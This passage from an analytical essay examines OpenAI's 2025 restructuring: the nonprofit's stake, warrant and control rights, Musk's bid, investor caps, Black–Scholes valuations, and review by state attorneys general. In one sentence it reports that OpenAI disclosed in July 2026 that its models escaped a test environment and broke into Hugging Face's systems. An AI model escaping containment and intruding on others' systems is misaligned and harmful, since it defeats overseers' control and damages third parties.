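All of this assumes that the nonprofit could use its control. Weiss argues that formal powers such as board seats can count for little when investors and business partners supply the money and computing power a start-up needs. Even well-meaning directors may give in rather than let the company fail. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman fits that account, and Chan Loui accepted that OpenAI might have taken too much outside money for the old structure to last. Still, investors made removing the nonprofit's control a condition of their funding, so they evidently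 did not consider it worthless.

In 2025 Chan Loui suggested a way to avoid pricing control. Since money was not the nonprofit's goal, it could accept a smaller stake and keep outsized voting rights over safety and AI development. The restructuring that October similarly separated money from control. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, the nonprofit can now sell its entire equity stake and still control the board.

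## What the nonprofit was offered and what it received

Under the first plan reported in the press, the nonprofit would have given up its control and its residual profits in exchange for about a quarter of the new company. In October 2024, The Information reported a stake of at least 25%, then worth $37.5 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported a figure of about $30 billion, with the final price still undecided.

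The cut was larger than it appears from those two figures, because OpenAI's value was rising. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the $30 billion with the $157 billion valuation of October 2024 and with the $340 billion at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money by January. The nonprofit would have owned about 19% of the company at the lower valuation and 9% at the higher one.

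### Musk's bid

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit and promised to match any higher bid. Nobody can buy a charity outright, so Obsolete treats this as an offer for its assets, mainly control of the company and the residual profits. Altman rejected the bid on social media and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

The bid was more than three times the figure reported in January, and the nonprofit's board would have had to explain why it was accepting less. Maryland's regulator had similarly faulted CareFirst because its directors did not press a rival bidder to pay more.

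But a rival's bid is weak evidence of fair market value. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and was suing to stop the conversion, so control of OpenAI may have been worth more to him than to any other buyer. He may also have expected a refusal. A rejected bid would cost him very little and could still make the restructuring more expensive, which Obsolete thought was the bid's likely purpose. The promise to match other offers may also have discouraged other bidders.

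The refusal doesn't prove that the assets were worth more than $97.4 billion either. A charity's directors can reject a high price if they think the buyer would damage its mission. The bid also offered one sum for both control and the residual profits, so it doesn't price them separately.

Musk's offer is more useful as a check on very low offers. It came to 32% of the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was discussing at the time. Obsolete applied control premiums of 20% to 70% to the same valuation and got $60 billion to $210 billion for control alone. Compared with either Musk's offer or Obsolete's range, $30 billion for control and all the residual profits is hard to defend.

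### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general influenced the outcome more than Musk's bid did. In December 2024 Jennings told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she would review any deal under Delaware's "entire fairness" test, which covers the price and how the parties reached it. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

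OpenAI also made clear in the May announcement that it would remove the profit caps. Later that year, in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject the plan.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. They all own the same type of ordinary stock, with no limit on returns.

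Most of the increase from $37.5 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's growth. A 25% stake would have been worth $125 billion at the October 2025 valuation, so the extra percentage point added only $5 billion. Compared with the first reported offer, the nonprofit mainly gained a warrant and kept control it would otherwise have lost.

### What happened to control

The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The table compares the nonprofit's position before and after the restructuring, based on Not For Private Gain's analysis and the attorneys general's documents.

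| Right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profits above investors' caps | All of them | None, because the caps are gone |
| Ordinary stake | About 2%, as reported in 2023 | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board had direct control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | The mission came before profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
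| Other business decisions | The mission came before profit | Directors weigh the mission alongside shareholders' interests |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right beyond its safety and appointment powers |

The loss of authority over AGI may matter less than it appears to in the table, because evidence at the 2026 trial indicated that Microsoft's access already extended to AGI.

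A committee of the nonprofit's board can delay or stop the release of a model. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares with the right to vote on directors. Under its agreement with the California Department of Justice, the company must give the nonprofit reasonable free access to its research, technology and staff, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. This access has financial value too, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of it.

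Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. While the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares, removing directors over its objection would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. If the nonprofit sold its ordinary shares, two-thirds would be enough, so its control would be somewhat weaker.

A more immediate weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

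Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, so Weissman's criticism now only partly holds. But there is still little sign of close supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. As of September, the group had found no evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company.

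A charity that keeps full control is not owed a control premium, but OpenAI's nonprofit gave up direct authority over most business decisions. It should have received something for that, though much less than for the complete loss of control planned in 2024.

### The warrant and the tax filing

The warrant partly replaces the residual profits. Its target is a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years, which requires average growth of 16.6% a year. The further the price is above the target when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit receives.

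OpenAI's total value would probably have to exceed $5 trillion, ten times its October 2025 valuation, for the warrant to pay out, because selling new shares raises a company's total value without raising the price of each share. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, for a total of $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot. The rights were separate from the 26% stake.

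Those rights are probably the warrant, which is the only right to further shares that OpenAI describes. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, also refers to the nonprofit's holdings as equity and warrants. The match is an inference, because the Times excerpt does not use the word "warrant".

If the $26.8 billion figure is correct, the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, can give an estimate of the warrant's size. The formula uses the current share price, the target price, the time remaining, an interest rate and the volatility, meaning how widely the price swings in a typical year. With a 4% interest rate and volatility of 40% to 60%, a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover roughly 10% to 25% of OpenAI's existing shares. This estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published the assumptions behind its figure.

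OpenAI's value has risen a lot since the filing date. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

The nonprofit's current stake is worth less than 26% of $1.25 trillion, because new shares reduce the percentage that existing shareholders own. The February investment alone would have reduced the nonprofit's 26% to about 22.6%. At that percentage, its shares were worth around $280 billion in November, or less if OpenAI issued other new shares in the meantime. The share price was at most two and a half times its October 2025 level, far below the warrant's target.

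### The case that the nonprofit got too little

Mittendorf is not known to have commented on the final terms, but other critics quickly attacked them. Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought it could plausibly exceed $500 billion. He quotes the Midas Project, which campaigns for accountability at AI companies, as writing that the caps had already entitled the nonprofit to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows".

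Mowshowitz's best argument is that OpenAI did not have to remove the caps on money it had already received, even if it needed to offer uncapped shares to raise new money. He also doubted that investors would have demanded refunds if the restructuring had failed, since they had bought in at much lower valuations and would have given up large paper gains by taking their money back.

OpenAI probably couldn't complete the deal without Microsoft, and Microsoft had little reason to agree if its own cap stayed in place. That may explain why the nonprofit gave up the caps on old investments, but it does not show that the nonprofit was paid enough for doing so.

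The old terms gave the nonprofit *D* − *C*, where *D* is again OpenAI's total distributions and *C* is the investors' combined caps. Its new shares entitle it to 26% of *D*. The two amounts are equal when *D* = *C* ÷ 0.74.

With the caps at about $275 billion, as in the 2023 agreement, the old terms were better for the nonprofit if OpenAI paid out more than $372 billion. OpenAI was already worth more than that on paper. But after the caps had risen 20% a year for 15 years, the old terms would have been better only if OpenAI paid out more than $5.7 trillion. A fast-growing company that needs cash is unlikely to pay out its profits early, so the rising caps help OpenAI's case considerably.

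The nonprofit still had more to gain from an extreme success under its old claim. The table uses Black–Scholes to estimate the claim's value in October 2025, assuming that OpenAI was worth $500 billion and would pay everything out after 15 years, with an interest rate of 4%.

| Volatility of OpenAI's value | Estimated value of the residual profits |
|---|---|
| 40% | $117 billion |
| 45% | $155 billion |
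| 50% | $194 billion |
| 60% | $266 billion |

If the warrant was worth about $27 billion, the nonprofit received roughly $157 billion in shares and rights. That is a fair exchange if volatility is 45%, but about $110 billion too little if it is 60%. Shares in large technology companies often have volatility of 30% to 40%, and younger companies' shares are usually more volatile, so a shortfall is likely but not certain.

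The estimates leave out the caps on newer investors' returns, and including them would reduce the value of the nonprofit's old claim. If the $26.6 billion from those investors had the earlier hypothetical five-times cap, and that cap rose at the same rate, the range would fall to between $85 billion and $235 billion.

None of these estimates produces a loss of $250 billion, Mowshowitz's figure. That figure is easier to reach if OpenAI was really worth $1 trillion, the valuation it reportedly hoped for in a public offering. At that value and 60% volatility, the residual profits would have been worth $640 billion and the 26% stake $260 billion. But this assumes that investors were paying half of what OpenAI was worth. The rise in its valuation to $1.25 trillion a year later does not prove this, because investors also took the risk that it would fall.

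Not For Private Gain was more cautious. It said the stake and warrant together were unlikely to match the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights under the projections OpenAI had shown investors, though such a match would be welcome. It gave no calculation because OpenAI had not disclosed the caps or the warrant's full terms.

The group also worried that the warrant's 15-year deadline would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. That concern is reasonable, but the old residual profits created a similar incentive, since they would have been very small unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

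### The case for the deal

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the restructuring gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Residual profits might not have arrived for decades, if ever, whereas shares have value now. The nonprofit also benefits if OpenAI has only ordinary success. Of $250 billion in total distributions, it would have received about $5.5 billion under the old rules, whereas a 26% stake would bring it $65 billion.

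Comparing the 26% with the earlier 2% makes the deal look better than it is, because the 2% did not include residual profits. The comparison is accurate only if investors never reach their caps.

Early access to money is also valuable only if the nonprofit uses it. It committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, with no public deadline. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025 and approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months to December 2026, according to IT之家. That is a large increase, but $1 billion is still less than 1% of its assets.

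The regulators' case depends more on control than on money. Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three aims, but the commitments she announced cover governance, safety and access to technology. Even Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the control terms. If the nonprofit's safety powers work, they may be worth more to its mission than another $100 billion in shares.

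### Who checked the price

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, whose coalition campaigned for the intervention, write that "no independent appraiser" has confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They warn that a court or regulator could therefore order OpenAI to transfer more equity.

Their claim is too strong if it means no outside expert examined the deal. Moelis analysed it for Delaware, and OpenAI's board had its own independent financial advisers. But neither Delaware's announcement nor OpenAI's description of the deal includes a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up. Without one, outsiders can't check which caps, growth rates or probabilities the advisers used.

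California's agreement gives even less assurance about the price. Attorney General Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on information and statements from OpenAI, including on whether the deal was financially fair. His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights.

OpenAI therefore can't treat California's agreement as proof that the price was fair. Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that the attorney general's office had confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI, but they did not say whether the investigation covered the price.
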